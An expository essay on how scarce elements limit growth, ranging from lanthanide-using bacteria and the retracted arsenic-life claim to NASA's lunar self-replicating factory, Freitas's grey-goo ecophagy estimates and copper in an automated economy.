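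The pond strain needed about 30 nanomoles of cerium per litre for full growth, compared with more than 320 for the volcanic species. Natural fresh water usually contains less than one nanomole per litre. But the strain could also grow on solid cerium oxide, which on its own released too little cerium to measure. After the bacteria had grown with the oxide, the water held 25 nanomoles of cerium per litre. Water in which the strain had grown dissolved some of the oxide even after the team filtered out the cells, so the bacteria probably release a substance that extracts the metal.

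Lanthanides are therefore scarce in water but not in rock. *Beneath the surface* (Bruger and Bazurto, 2026) puts cerium at about 62 milligrams per kilogram of the Earth's crust, almost the same as copper. Bruger and Bazurto think a lanthanide shortage is unlikely to limit the enzyme in most environments, because bacteria can dissolve these metals and need very little of them. They also think the lanthanide enzyme evolved before the calcium one. If so, calcium replaced lanthanides, and the volcanic species depends on lanthanides because its ancestors either never acquired the calcium enzyme or lost it.

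Methane-eating microbes may even use enough lanthanides to lower the levels in seawater. In May 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, methane-rich water deep in the Gulf of Mexico contained unusually little dissolved lanthanum, cerium, praseodymium and neodymium. By October 2011 the deficit had disappeared.

### The claim that arsenic could replace phosphorus

Arsenic lies directly below phosphorus in the periodic table, and its common form in water, arsenate, closely resembles phosphate. This helps make arsenate poisonous, because cells can mistake it for phosphate. The compounds they would build with it are far less stable than those built with phosphate. In water, arsenic compounds usually break down in seconds or minutes, while phosphorus compounds can last for years or much longer, according to The Scientist.

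In 2010 a team led by Felisa Wolfe-Simon described a bacterium, GFAJ-1, that seemed to have overcome this problem. It came from Mono Lake, a salty, arsenic-rich lake in California. *A bacterium that can grow by using arsenic instead of phosphorus* (Wolfe-Simon, Switzer Blum and colleagues, 2010) reports that it multiplied more than 20-fold in six days with arsenate and no added phosphate. It grew faster with phosphate, and did not grow when given neither. Cells grown on arsenate contained 0.02% phosphorus by dry weight, compared with 0.54% in those given phosphate. The team also detected arsenic in the DNA it extracted, and took this as evidence that arsenate had replaced some of the phosphate in the DNA's backbone.

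However, the medium with no added phosphate still contained about 3.1 micromoles per litre from impurities in the salts. Wolfe-Simon and colleagues measured about 9 femtograms of phosphorus in each well-fed cell (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram). At that amount per cell, the impurities would be enough for more than 10 million cells per millilitre, and cells that save phosphorus would need less. The growth could therefore have been an extreme case of saving phosphorus rather than replacing it.

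Two papers in 2012 tested the claim with the same strain. *GFAJ-1 is an arsenate-resistant, phosphate-dependent organism* (2012) reports that, with arsenate present, the strain grew at 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre but not below 0.3. Some sugars containing arsenic appeared in the cell extracts, but further experiments showed that they formed without the cells' involvement.

In *Absence of detectable arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells*, Reaves, Sinha and colleagues (2012) could not grow the strain in the original medium, even with plenty of phosphate, until they added a nutrient such as the amino acid glutamate. It then grew equally well with and without arsenate, and the final number of cells depended on the amount of phosphate. They suggest that the first team's arsenate may have contained an impurity that had the same effect as glutamate, which would explain why that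 team saw growth only with arsenate. Nobody has confirmed this.

Reaves and colleagues then purified the DNA more thoroughly. Washing it with water removed most of the arsenic, so that arsenic had not been part of the molecule. They found no bound arsenate, though they could have detected it at about 0.1% of the level of phosphorus, and the original estimate was 4%. The DNA also stayed in long pieces after two months in storage, when it should have fallen apart if about one link in 25 had contained arsenic.

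GFAJ-1 survives in Mono Lake mainly by distinguishing phosphate from arsenate. Weizmann USA's *Exploring the Physical World* describes later work on the proteins that bring phosphate into bacterial cells, which found that this species strongly prefers phosphate to arsenate. Reaves and colleagues argue that organisms generally deal with a toxic mimic such as arsenate by selecting the right substance at several stages, rather than by building the mimic into their molecules.

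The journal *Science* retracted the 2010 paper in July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts 'arsenic life' paper* (2025) reports that the editors alleged no fraud. They said the journal's standards for retraction had expanded to include papers whose experiments do not support their key conclusions, and in a separate blog post they blamed contamination. Most of the authors objected. They stood by their data, said they had answered the contamination argument in 2011, and argued that disputes over interpretation are a normal part of science. One author, Ariel Anbar, added that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced the original conditions. Vergano's *'Arsenic Life' Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports that the chemist Steven Benner, an early critic of the claim, also opposed the retraction because he thought a paper could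 be wrong and still stay in print.

The objections to the retraction are reasonable, but they don't show that the claim is right. Anbar's point about growth conditions could explain why the teams saw different growth, but it doesn't explain how arsenic that washes off with water could be part of the DNA. Bruce Alberts, the journal's editor when the paper appeared, asked why the authors had not done the obvious further experiments in the years since.

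### Functions that cells can and cannot replace

Organisms have evolved substitutes for metals in electron carriers and several enzymes, and for phosphorus in many membrane lipids. They usually make a different molecule rather than putting a new atom into the old one. Flavodoxin and plastocyanin are separate proteins with their own genes, and the lanthanide enzyme has a slightly different structure that fits a larger atom. An electron carrier only has to pick up and release electrons at a suitable energy, and more than one chemical structure can do that.

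No known organism has replaced the phosphorus in DNA, RNA or ATP. DNA has to stay intact in water at least as long as a cell takes to copy it, and a backbone containing arsenate would break far too soon. A cell that replaced the phosphate in its DNA would also need different enzymes to copy, read and repair it, because the existing ones all work with a phosphate backbone.

Most substitutions therefore reduce the need for an element without ending it. An alga that uses both flavodoxin and plastocyanin still needs iron, since each photosystem I contains 12 iron atoms. The calcium enzyme is an exception because it lets these bacteria process methanol without lanthanides, and they aren't known to need lanthanides for anything else.

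## A self-replicating factory on the Moon and designs that avoid rare elements

The designers of a self-replicating machine can choose which elements it needs, unlike a bacterium, which inherits its requirements. In 1980 a NASA summer study at the University of Santa Clara in California sketched a factory that would copy itself on the Moon from lunar soil. The soil contains most of the elements that industry uses, but many only in traces, so the team had to decide which ones the factory could do without, in effect applying the law of the minimum at the design stage.

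### The seed factory and its three tests

The factory would start as a 100-tonne "seed". *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes robots that dig up soil, a chemical plant that separates it into elements, workshops that make and assemble parts, and a roof of solar cells for power. After a year of setting up, the seed would make 100 tonnes of machinery a year, enough for one copy of itself. Freitas and Zachary (1981) calculated that if every new machine immediately helped to build the next, output could pass 4 billion tonnes a year after 18 years, roughly as much as all human industry produced at the time.

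This growth depends on closure, the factory's ability to supply everything it needs to copy itself. Materials closure is the share of a replicator's mass that it can make from the materials around it. A vitamin part is a part or material that the replicator cannot make and must receive from outside. For example, humans must eat vitamin C, which most other vertebrates make for themselves (Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

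To pass the study's three tests, the factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough.

The first test is hard because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a design lacks 100 kinds of part, and the machines that make them need 50 new kinds. If the machines for those 50 need another 25, and the number keeps halving, the list ends at 200 kinds. If each missing kind adds 0.9 new kinds on average, the list ends at 1,000, and if each adds one or more, it never ends. The list can end, because the machines in an industrial economy together make all of that economy's machines. Freitas and Gilbreath said that nobody knew how small such a set of machines could be.

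### The extraction ratio

For the second test, Freitas and Zachary used the extraction ratio, the mass of raw material that a factory must process to obtain enough of an element for one unit mass of product. Let O be the element's share of the product, I its share of the soil, and E the fraction of it that the chemical plant recovers. A kilogram of product needs O kilograms of the element, and a kilogram of soil yields E × I kilograms. The extraction ratio is therefore

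R = O/(E × I)

The table applies this to an invented product with four elements. The soil figures are Freitas and Gilbreath's averages for the maria, the Moon's dark plains. E is 93%, the value they used for every element.

| Element | Share of product | Share of lunar soil | Extraction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 60% | 13.2% | 4.9 |
| Aluminium | 20% | 6.8% | 3.2 |
| Silicon | 19% | 20.4% | 1.0 |
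| Copper | 1% | 0.00144% | 747 |

A 100-tonne copy of this factory would need 60 tonnes of iron, which it could get from 490 tonnes of soil. It would need only one tonne of copper, but that would take almost 75,000 tonnes of soil.

The factory can extract every element from the same pile of soil, because the soil still holds its copper after the plant has removed the iron. The pile only has to be large enough for the element that requires the most soil, so the extraction ratio of the whole factory is the largest ratio in the table, 747.

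This is the law of the minimum in another form. A mass M of soil supplies M × E × I of each element, which is S in the minimum formula, and the need O is q. Each element allows S/q = M/R of product, so the element with the largest R allows the least. If the plant could recover only one element from each pile, the ratios would have to be added, giving 756 instead. The difference is small when one element accounts for most of the total.

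A kilogram of seawater contains a fixed amount of each element, but a factory on the Moon can keep digging more soil. A trace element therefore limits how fast the factory can grow, and it limits total growth only when the factory runs out of soil within reach.

### What the last few percent cost

From 4.9 tonnes of soil per tonne of product, the factory in the example gets all the iron, aluminium and silicon it needs, but less than 1% of the copper. This is enough to make 99% of its mass, a materials closure of 99%. To make the last 1%, it must process about 150 times as much soil.

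Freitas and Zachary found the same pattern in three more realistic estimates of what a factory might contain.

| Basis of the estimate | Number of elements | Extraction ratio for full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Materials used by US industry, 1972–76 | 84 | 2,984 |
| Average non-fuel materials used in the US, 1968 | 28 | 1,631 |
| The study's own lunar factory | 18 | 45 |

In all three, closure passed 90% at an extraction ratio between 2 and 14. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the remaining few percent would take 10 to 1,000 times as much soil. They suggested that importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth might be cheaper, unless the factory had to be fully independent.

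None of these ratios describes a working design. The 84-element estimate is based on the purchases of a whole economy, including materials for goods that a factory would never need, so it overstates the minimum. The 18-element estimate is the team's rough idea of what the seed would contain. To prove full closure, the team would have needed to calculate how much of each element every machine required, which Freitas and Gilbreath said was beyond the scope of the study.

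The team kept the list to 18 elements partly by finding substitutes for rare ones. Chemical plants usually make sulfuric acid with a platinum or vanadium catalyst, and both metals are rare in lunar soil. The team proposed iron oxide or powdered ceramic instead. For nitric acid, which industry also makes with platinum, they suggested passing nitrogen and oxygen through an electric arc, although this converts at most about 2.5% of the gas.

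Even with the short list of elements, the factory had barely enough hydrogen. At a trial extraction ratio of 40 tonnes of soil per tonne of factory, a 100-tonne copy would use 4,000 tonnes of soil containing about 200 kilograms of hydrogen. The chemical plant needed 190 kilograms for the water, ammonia and acids that separate and purify the other elements, which left 10 for leaks. This budget assumed that the plant would recover all the hydrogen in the soil. At 93% recovery, it would get only 186 kilograms, 4 less than it needed.

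Freitas and Gilbreath listed five remedies for a shortage of hydrogen: use less, process more soil, dig where the soil is richer in it, take longer than a year, or import some. Cells short of iron likewise use less of it, grow more slowly or rely on a better source.

### Uniform soil and 93% recovery

The calculation assumes that the factory digs only soil of average composition. The extraction ratio is inversely proportional to an element's concentration, so a deposit with ten times the average copper concentration would lower the ratio in the example from 747 to about 75. Such deposits may exist for some metals. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), Ellery proposes looking for nickel and cobalt in the remains of iron-rich asteroids that struck the Moon, which may show up as magnetic anomalies.

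The composition of ordinary lunar soil also varies from grain to grain. About 0.5% of the soil is metallic iron, which a magnet can pull out. This metal contains about 5% nickel, roughly 300 times the concentration in the soil as a whole. The extraction ratio counts every tonne of soil equally, whether it is passed under a magnet or dissolved in acid, so it can exaggerate the work involved.

The assumed 93% recovery has the opposite effect. Freitas and Zachary took it from two earlier papers, one of them about extracting aluminium, titanium, iron, magnesium and oxygen, which are abundant in lunar soil. A plant may recover a much smaller share of an element present at 14 parts per million. If the plant recovered 10% of the copper, the ratio in the example would rise to about 6,900. The ratios for the 84-element factory are therefore less certain than those for a factory built mostly from common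 metals.

### Auxons: machines made from desert dirt

The physicists Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt planned from the start to do without rare elements. In 1995 they proposed auxons, small specialised robots that would build more robots and solar panels from desert dirt. The colony would double every three to six months.

Their chemical process separates the ten most common elements in the dirt. Hot silicon strips oxygen from iron, magnesium and other metals, and becomes silica. Carbon turns the silica back into silicon and forms carbon monoxide, which reacts with hydrogen to give carbon and water. Electricity splits the water to recover the hydrogen. After a first supply of silicon and carbon, the process needs no outside reagents.

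They chose this route partly to avoid cryolite, a fluorine mineral used in aluminium smelting, because fluorine is scarce. The NASA team planned to use fluorine and recycle it. Their plant for dissolving soil in hydrofluoric acid would hold about 90 kilograms of fluorine, and the 4,000 tonnes of soil needed to build one copy of the factory contain about 400 kilograms. Because the factory can reuse a reagent's atoms many times, a rare reagent is much less of a problem than a rare ingredient.

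Bass reports in *Robot, Build Thyself* that Lackner and Wendt had outlined a system with closure. Freitas and Merkle disagree. Lackner and Wendt listed the elements in the dirt, but not those in the robots, furnaces, sensors or chip-making plant. Nobody can calculate an extraction ratio for the colony without knowing the proportion of each element in that equipment, so Lackner and Wendt showed closure only for the chemicals in the process. The process also runs at up to 2,300°C, and Lackner and Wendt acknowledged that hydrogen would very likely leak at 1,800°C.

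Bass also reports Lackner and Wendt's reply to the worry about poor ore, which is that the machines can process more dirt. This works for iron, which makes up about 5% of ordinary dirt and 30% of a good ore, a sixfold difference. It works much less well for trace elements, and Lackner and Wendt warned that processing far more material than the machines contain would greatly increase energy use and slow growth.

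### Ellery's iron machines

Ellery, a Canadian space engineer, designs the machines around materials the Moon can supply. Most parts would be iron or steel. Glass would serve as insulation, and Kovar, an alloy with 53% iron, 29% nickel and 17% cobalt, would replace copper in wires.

Replacing copper with Kovar can create a new shortage, of cobalt. If Kovar replaced the copper in the worked example gram for gram, the highest ratio for the wiring would fall from 747 to 45, with cobalt as the limiting input. But Kovar's electrical resistance is nearly 30 times that of copper. The wires would have to be about 27 times as heavy to carry current equally well, which would raise the ratio for cobalt to about 1,200. The swap makes sense only with thin wires that waste more power, or with cobalt from a richer source such as asteroid metal. Aluminium conducts far better than Kovar and is common in lunar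 soil, but Ellery left it out to avoid a separate electrolysis process.

Tool steel has a similar problem, because it contains at least 9% tungsten. If tool steel made up just 1% of a factory, the extraction ratio for tungsten from average lunar soil would be about 2,700.

Ellery also replaces microchips with vacuum tubes, which control a current with a heated filament and need mainly nickel, tungsten and glass. A modern chip plant costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes. Computers can run on tubes instead, as the wartime British computer Colossus did with 2,400 of them. Tubes can also last a long time, and one in a BBC transmitter worked for more than 26 years.

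Ellery would store programs in tiny magnetic rings, but each ring holds only one bit, so a large memory would be heavy. The 1980 seed needed 272 billion bits. If each ring weighed a milligram, that memory would weigh 272 tonnes, almost three times as much as the seed. Ellery hopes to need far less memory by printing circuits that act like networks of nerve cells, with each circuit designed for a particular job. A circuit with two artificial nerve cells steered a small robot around obstacles, a much simpler task than running a factory.

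Ellery (2025), in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, continues this approach, judging a design by its ratio of physical output to input. A substitution counts as an improvement only if the factory gains more output than the input the extra equipment requires.

### Importing vitamin parts

A factory can avoid many of these substitutions by importing the parts that are hardest to make. At 96% closure, it imports only 4% of its mass. Freitas and Merkle cite an argument for importing microchips first, because making a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

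However, the imports have to grow as fast as the factory. A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of vitamin parts for its first copy, but its tenth doubling needs 2,560 tonnes. If Earth can send only 50 tonnes a year, the factory can add at most 1,000 tonnes a year, however much soil and sunlight it has. Its growth then becomes linear, like that of a population with a steady supply of a scarce nutrient.

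The Autofac, a recent proposal for use on Earth, is designed to rely on vitamin parts. It is a metal shed about a metre on each side, with small machine tools, robot arms and a link to an AI system in a data centre. It would build a copy of itself in an estimated five weeks from a 60-kilogram package of steel castings, electronics and other supplies. Steel makes up 92% of the supplies by mass, and lubricant and cutting fluid another 6%. The last 2% includes chips, copper wire, insulation and grinding wheels. These shares are rough, since they come from scaling down the US economy.

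Later, groups of Autofacs would share a steel mill and make steel from local rock. Each new machine would still need a starter pack weighing about a kilogram, so a billion machines would need about a million tonnes of packs. The steel and electricity would be of little use unless an outside industry could expand chip production at the same pace.

Critics object that the Autofac depends on its starter pack more than the pack's mass suggests, because the pack contains the most complex parts. They also argue that replacing specialised materials with steel would make the machines less efficient than ordinary industry. The case for the Autofac is that it doesn't need full closure, because it only has to make goods worth more than its supplies, and that a design with fewer kinds of part may copy itself faster.

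Designers can also use a vitamin part to limit replication. Ellery's lunar machines would import ordinary salt as a source of sodium and chlorine for making silicone plastics and some sensors. They would recycle these elements, but each new factory would need its own supply, so whoever controlled the salt could stop the machines from multiplying. This works only while the machines lack the equipment to extract sodium and chlorine from the soil, and the 1980 factory was designed to extract both.

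### Processing more soil and growing slowly

A factory could also keep a long list of elements, import nothing and accept a high extraction ratio. This makes the third test, speed, much harder to pass. The 1980 design processes about 40 tonnes of soil a year for each tonne of factory, so the time to make a copy is

years per copy = R/40

At a ratio of 45, the factory takes just over a year to copy itself. The copper in the worked example raises this to 19 years, and the 84-element factory would take 75 years. Freitas had earlier estimated that a version extracting 84 elements from asteroid material, with a ratio of 26,800, would take 500 years.

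Adding chemical plant helps only up to a point, because the factory must also copy that plant. At a ratio of 40, the plant already makes up an estimated 18 to 78 tonnes of the 100-tonne seed. At a ratio of 2,984, even with the lowest estimate, a factory made entirely of chemical plant would take about 14 years to copy itself.

If the machines wear out after 20 years but a copy takes 75, the factory cannot replace its losses and shrinks. A high ratio can therefore prevent growth even though the soil contains plenty of every element.

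As a compromise, Freitas and Gilbreath suggested that the factory use only the short list of elements while it grows and add equipment for rarer ones, such as the platinum metals, once it is full-sized. By then it would have far more machinery to process soil and would no longer have to double every year.

### Wire insulation, furnace linings and chips

Marinko (2026), in *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that the few percent of a replicator that it cannot make itself are its hardest parts to make. The essay is about probes that would copy themselves using material from asteroids, but several of its objections apply equally to the Moon. Marinko attributes a closure of 90 to 96% to the 1980 study, but that figure came from earlier designs for factories that did not copy themselves.

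One objection concerns wire insulation, which on Earth is nearly always an organic plastic made by the petrochemical industry. Glass fibre, mica and ceramics are brittle and hard to apply to thin wires. Readers replied that glass would work at low voltages, and that a factory could make plastics from the carbon in asteroids. Lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, and *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) treats this scarcity of organic material as a basic constraint on lunar designs.

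Ellery proposes insulating the wires with silicone, a flexible plastic with a backbone of silicon and oxygen. The 1980 budget left about 200 kilograms of carbon after the main uses, enough for about 600 kilograms of common silicone. That much silicone also contains about 50 kilograms of hydrogen, a quarter of the supply, which was already allocated to the chemical plant. Processing enough extra soil to provide this hydrogen would raise the extraction ratio from 40 to about 50. A lack of elements therefore need not prevent the factory from insulating its wires, but nobody has yet shown that machines could make silicone from lunar soil and coat wires with it.

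Marinko also doubts that a factory could make its own furnace linings, since making them requires a furnace that is already lined. The seed would arrive with working furnaces, so it would only have to make new linings before the old ones wore out. Marinko knows of no study that gives a detailed process flowsheet for such a loop. Freitas and Gilbreath give a flowsheet with equations for their acid plant, but it ends with separated metals and oxides and does not cover turning them into linings.

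The doubts about chips are harder to answer. Marinko asks whether chip packaging can be made without organic materials, which seems possible because manufacturers on Earth already make ceramic packages. But a modern chip plant uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, and Freitas and Gilbreath allowed about 7 tonnes for all the seed's electronics production. Supplying the elements is a small part of the problem, since the seed needs only a few kilograms of the dopants that control how its chips conduct.

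It is an open question whether a 100-tonne factory could make every part of its chip-making machines. Speed is a lesser obstacle. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a machine weighing several tons and making one chip a minute would produce its own weight in chips in 24 days.

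## Microscopic replicators feeding on living matter

In 1986 the engineer K. Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating machines the size of bacteria might spread through the environment and turn it into copies of themselves, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) estimated how fast this could happen and proposed the more formal name "global ecophagy", meaning the eating of the world's ecosystems.

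Nobody has built such a machine. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* considers it highly uncertain whether anyone could build one, and notes that someone would have to design it deliberately. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's view that the laws of physics do not appear to rule it out.

### Living matter as a source of carbon

Freitas's hypothetical machines would consist largely of diamondoid, a stiff, diamond-like material. Carbon makes up about 23% of living matter by weight but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Living matter also contains chemical energy, which most rock lacks. A diamondoid replicator would therefore do much better feeding on organisms than on rock. A machine built mainly of aluminium would do better on rock, because aluminium makes up 8% of the crust and almost none of the human body.

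Freitas estimated that the smallest workable machine would contain about 70 million atoms. Two tiny arms would assemble the copy, each placing about a million atoms or molecules a second. Allowing some margin, Freitas put the minimum copying time at about 100 seconds. The fastest-growing bacteria take 15 to 20 minutes to copy themselves.

### Sulfur and the other scarce elements

The figure of 100 seconds is for food that contains every element in the right proportion. To correct for real food, Freitas took three published designs for diamondoid parts: a motion controller, a neon pump and a differential gear. He divided each element's share of the designs by its share of living matter or of the crust, whichever share was larger. The human body represented living matter.

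The pump, for example, is 7.98% sulfur. Living matter is a better source of sulfur than the crust, since the human body contains 0.197% and the crust 0.052%. A machine with the pump's composition would have to digest 41 times its mass for each copy (7.98/0.197), and Freitas assumed that copying would take 41 times as long. This ratio is calculated in the same way as the lunar factory's extraction ratio, but assumes that every atom is recovered.

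| Element | Share of the designs | Share of the human body | Share of the crust | Copying time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur | 3.65–7.98% | 0.197% | 0.052% | 19–41 |
| Fluorine | 0–0.77% | 0.0037% | 0.030% | up to 26 |
| Nitrogen | 3.56–25.19% | 1.30% | 0.0046% | 3–19 |
| Phosphorus | 0–9.43% | 0.706% | 0.118% | up to 13 |
| Carbon | 19.87–57.71% | 22.9% | 0.032% | 1–3 |
| Silicon | 4.13–52.60% | 0.026% | 27.7% | 1–2 |

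Oxygen and hydrogen cause no delay. Silicon causes little, but only if the machine can also extract it from soil or rock.

Under the law of the minimum, the element with the largest factor limits growth. That element is sulfur for the pump and the gear, and fluorine for the controller, where fluorine has a factor of 26 compared with 19 for sulfur. None of the three parts is a replicator, and a complete machine would combine many parts, so nobody knows how much sulfur it would contain.

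It is also uncertain what the replicators would feed on. Most living matter on land is in plants, especially trees, and wood contains much less nitrogen and sulfur than the human body does, so both factors would be higher in a forest.

### From 100 seconds to an hour

A factor of 41 lengthens a copying time of 100 seconds to 4,100 seconds, a little over an hour. The machine would then take about four times as long to reproduce as the fastest bacteria, but the population would still grow exponentially. By Freitas's formula, a single machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could convert the biosphere in about two hours. At 4,100 seconds per copy, the conversion would take about three and a half days. Both figures ignore the time the machines would need to spread around the world.

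The factor of 41 also assumes that gathering food takes as long as building the copy, although Freitas derived the 100 seconds from the speed of the arms. If the machine could gather ideal food in 10 seconds while the arms worked, real food would take 410 seconds, and copying would slow about fourfold. But digesting 41 times its own mass of wood, leaves and soil might take much longer than Freitas assumed.

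Freitas compares the sulfur shortage to the iron shortage that limits plankton in the open ocean. The comparison works for the speed of growth but less well for total growth, because plankton can use up the iron in their water, whereas these machines can get more sulfur by digesting more organisms until none are left.

### How much the biosphere could support

Freitas put the stock limit at about 23% of the mass of all living things, because that is their carbon content. This assumes the machines are pure carbon. The three designs are only 20 to 58% carbon, so if carbon were the only limit, their total mass could reach between 40% and slightly over 100% of the mass of living things.

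Sulfur would allow much less. If a machine must digest 41 times its own mass for each copy, converting the whole biosphere would yield machines with only one forty-first of its mass, or about 2.5%. At the lowest sulfur content in the table, the limit is 5.4%. Reaching 23% with the pump's composition would take about nine times as much sulfur as all living things contain.

The machines could look for the missing sulfur in rock or seawater. They would have to process a mass of average rock more than 30 times that of the biosphere. Seawater contains over 10,000 times the missing amount, dissolved as sulfate, but by Freitas's figures 99.98% of living matter is on land, so the machines would have to carry sulfur inland or carbon out to sea.

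A lower stock limit would not protect the biosphere, however. The machines would still digest all of it but make fewer copies. When sulfur is scarce, they destroy more living matter to make each copy.

Freitas estimates that waste heat is a tighter limit than any element, because at 100 megajoules per kilogram of machine, the replicators would need about 20 months to consume the biosphere without warming the Earth by more than about 4°C.

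### Leaving out the sulfur

Designers could also change the machines' composition. Freitas expected that careful choices could probably avoid most of the delay from phosphorus, nitrogen and fluorine. Sulfur may be avoidable as well. Merkle's *A Proposed Metabolism for a Hydrocarbon Assembler* (1997) describes a machine that would make only stiff hydrocarbons, which contain just carbon and hydrogen. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research project that Freitas and Merkle led, lists natural gas, propane or acetylene as the main input for a diamondoid factory, with small amounts of elements such as oxygen, nitrogen or silicon.

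If a replicator were almost pure carbon, it would need to digest only about four times its own mass. Carbon would then be the limiting input, and Freitas's 23% would be roughly the right stock limit. But the Nanofactory Collaboration's design is a desktop device with purified feedstock, electric power and cooling. Merkle writes in *Molecular building blocks and development strategies for molecular nanotechnology* that existing proposals need highly reactive tools working in a vacuum or a noble gas. A machine feeding on leaves would have to maintain those conditions inside itself.

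Freitas also considered machines made of silicon, aluminium, iron, titanium and oxygen, which would grow on bare rock like lichens. These elements are so common that sunlight, rather than any element, would limit growth. Even if the machines covered all the land and captured 30% of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of the biosphere.

### A replicator made from air

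Freitas's most radical proposal for avoiding the scarce elements was a machine made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen. Such machines, which he called "aerovores", would float in the air, run on sunlight and take all their materials from atmospheric gases. The motion controller comes fairly close to this composition, since these four elements make up 91% of its weight.

The remaining 9% matters because air contains so little of the other elements. To estimate the copying time, Freitas calculated how often gas molecules would strike a spherical machine. Binding sites cover a tenth of its surface, and a site needs about 100 collisions to capture a molecule. The results for a machine with a radius of one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) are as follows.

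| Element | Share of the machine | Source in air | Time to collect enough for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen | 28% | Nitrogen gas | 0.9 seconds |
| Oxygen | 8% | Oxygen gas | 0.9 seconds |
| Hydrogen | 2% | Water vapour | 20 seconds to 1.7 hours |
| Carbon | 62% | Carbon dioxide | 3.4 hours |

Carbon is the limiting input, as it is for a pure-carbon machine on the ground, but here it is limiting because air contains so little carbon dioxide. If the machine also needed sulfur at the controller's 3.65%, the same method would give roughly four years per copy. Phosphorus is so rare in air that a machine needing it could hardly grow at all.

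Smaller machines copy themselves faster because they have more surface area for their mass. At a tenth of the radius, collecting the carbon takes about 20 minutes. But ultraviolet light would soon destroy a machine that small, so Freitas added a graphite shield and settled on a radius of 275 nanometres and a copying time of about 46 minutes.

The air holds enough carbon for 840 billion tonnes of these machines, but they would run short of sunlight much sooner. A population that started from a single machine could block the sun in about two days, after using at most 0.2% of the air's carbon. From then on, extra machines would only shade one another, and growth would become linear, as it does for any replicator with a fixed daily supply. Using up the rest of the carbon would take another 72 days.

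All this depends on whether a CHON machine can work. Freitas thought it would be very difficult but possible in theory. Finney (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, was more doubtful, because most fairly large designs include some heavier atoms and the proposed methods for building them often use additional elements. No known organism is a CHON replicator either, since all of them also need phosphorus and sulfur.

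The tools used to build such a machine may need other elements even if the finished machine does not. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined the research behind these machines, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested an AI might build. One proposed tool would place two carbon atoms at a time on a diamond surface, holding them with two atoms of germanium or silicon. In an early simulation, the silicon version always failed and the germanium version failed four times out of five, but in a later one the germanium version always worked.

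A tool can place many carbon atoms with the same two germanium atoms, so a replicator would need very little germanium. But every copy would need its own tool, and a replicator that fed on air (an aerovore) would have no source of germanium, which would therefore be a vitamin part, one that has to be supplied from outside. A successful aerovore would need a tool made only of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, or one that used silicon from airborne dust.

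Experiments did not get far enough to show whether four elements would be enough. The Nanofactory Collaboration's one experimental team gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface was extremely hard to image. According to titotal, the project never placed even a few carbon atoms on diamond. This is strong evidence that the engineering is hard.

### Replicators on uneven planets

Living matter is a fairly consistent food for replicators, but rock and ice vary much more in composition. *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* argues from this variation that tiny replicators could not convert whole planets, though some science fiction and forecasts assume they could.

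The argument starts from the premise that any machine needs a roughly fixed set of elements in roughly fixed proportions. The inner planets consist mostly of iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium, with only a small fraction of a percent of carbon, hydrogen and nitrogen. The outer layers of the icy moons contain little besides carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen. Only oxygen is abundant in both places, so a machine designed for one would fail in the other. Using trace elements would not solve the problem, because a tiny supply of an element can support only a tiny amount of machinery.

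Sending a different design to each planet leaves the same problem on a smaller scale. A machine that matched the average composition of Mars would be 36% iron and 9% magnesium. It might land on a wide plain made almost entirely of silicon and oxygen, or near a pole, surrounded by ice.

Suppose a machine is half iron and half silicon. One site has 90 tonnes of iron and 10 of silicon, and another has the reverse. Each site can support 20 tonnes of machines, for a total of 40. Moving 40 tonnes of iron to the second site and 40 tonnes of silicon to the first would raise that total to 200.

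One reader replied that the machines could carry several designs and build whichever suited the local materials, since storing the extra instructions would take few resources. The methane-eating bacteria with both a lanthanide enzyme and a calcium enzyme already do this for one part, but replacing the main structural material would be a far bigger change. The essay's author doubts that anyone could design one assembler mostly from silicon and oxygen, another from CHON, and others for everything in between, especially as each would also have to cope with a different mix of trace elements. Storage may also be a problem in a microscopic machine, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expects even one full set of blueprints to take up significant space.

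Another reader thought that a capable enough designer could probably find several ways to do each job. The reader also pointed out that silicon and oxygen make up only about 75% of the crust. The rest includes aluminium, iron and other useful metals. This answers the objection for ordinary rock, but not for ice or nearly pure silica.

Transport would solve the problem of local shortages more directly. The essay accepts this, but argues that tiny machines would have to join into large vehicles and clear roads to move material efficiently, and that it would then make sense to process everything in central factories. At that point there would be little reason for the machines to be microscopic. The second reader largely agreed, and expected tiny replicators to start by building larger machines, which would do most of the work and need not copy themselves. The essayist accepted most of this.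 The larger machines would avoid local shortages, but the system would also need the materials to build them.

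## Copper in an economy that builds itself

The industrial economy as a whole already makes all its own machines, though nobody has shown that a small factory could make every part it contains. The economy cannot make workers, so human labour is in effect its vitamin part. If AI and robots could do all the work, industry would become a replicator, and its growth would depend on how quickly machines can produce more machines.

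Copper is a good test of whether a scarce metal would limit the growth of an economy that builds itself. Almost all electrical equipment contains it, its ores have been getting poorer for more than a century, and known deposits hold only about twice as much copper as people have already mined. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated in 2026 that poorer ores would barely slow an automated economy. His reasoning holds for the first doubling or two, but further growth would need copper from undiscovered deposits. Even the early doublings may need mines that take years to open.

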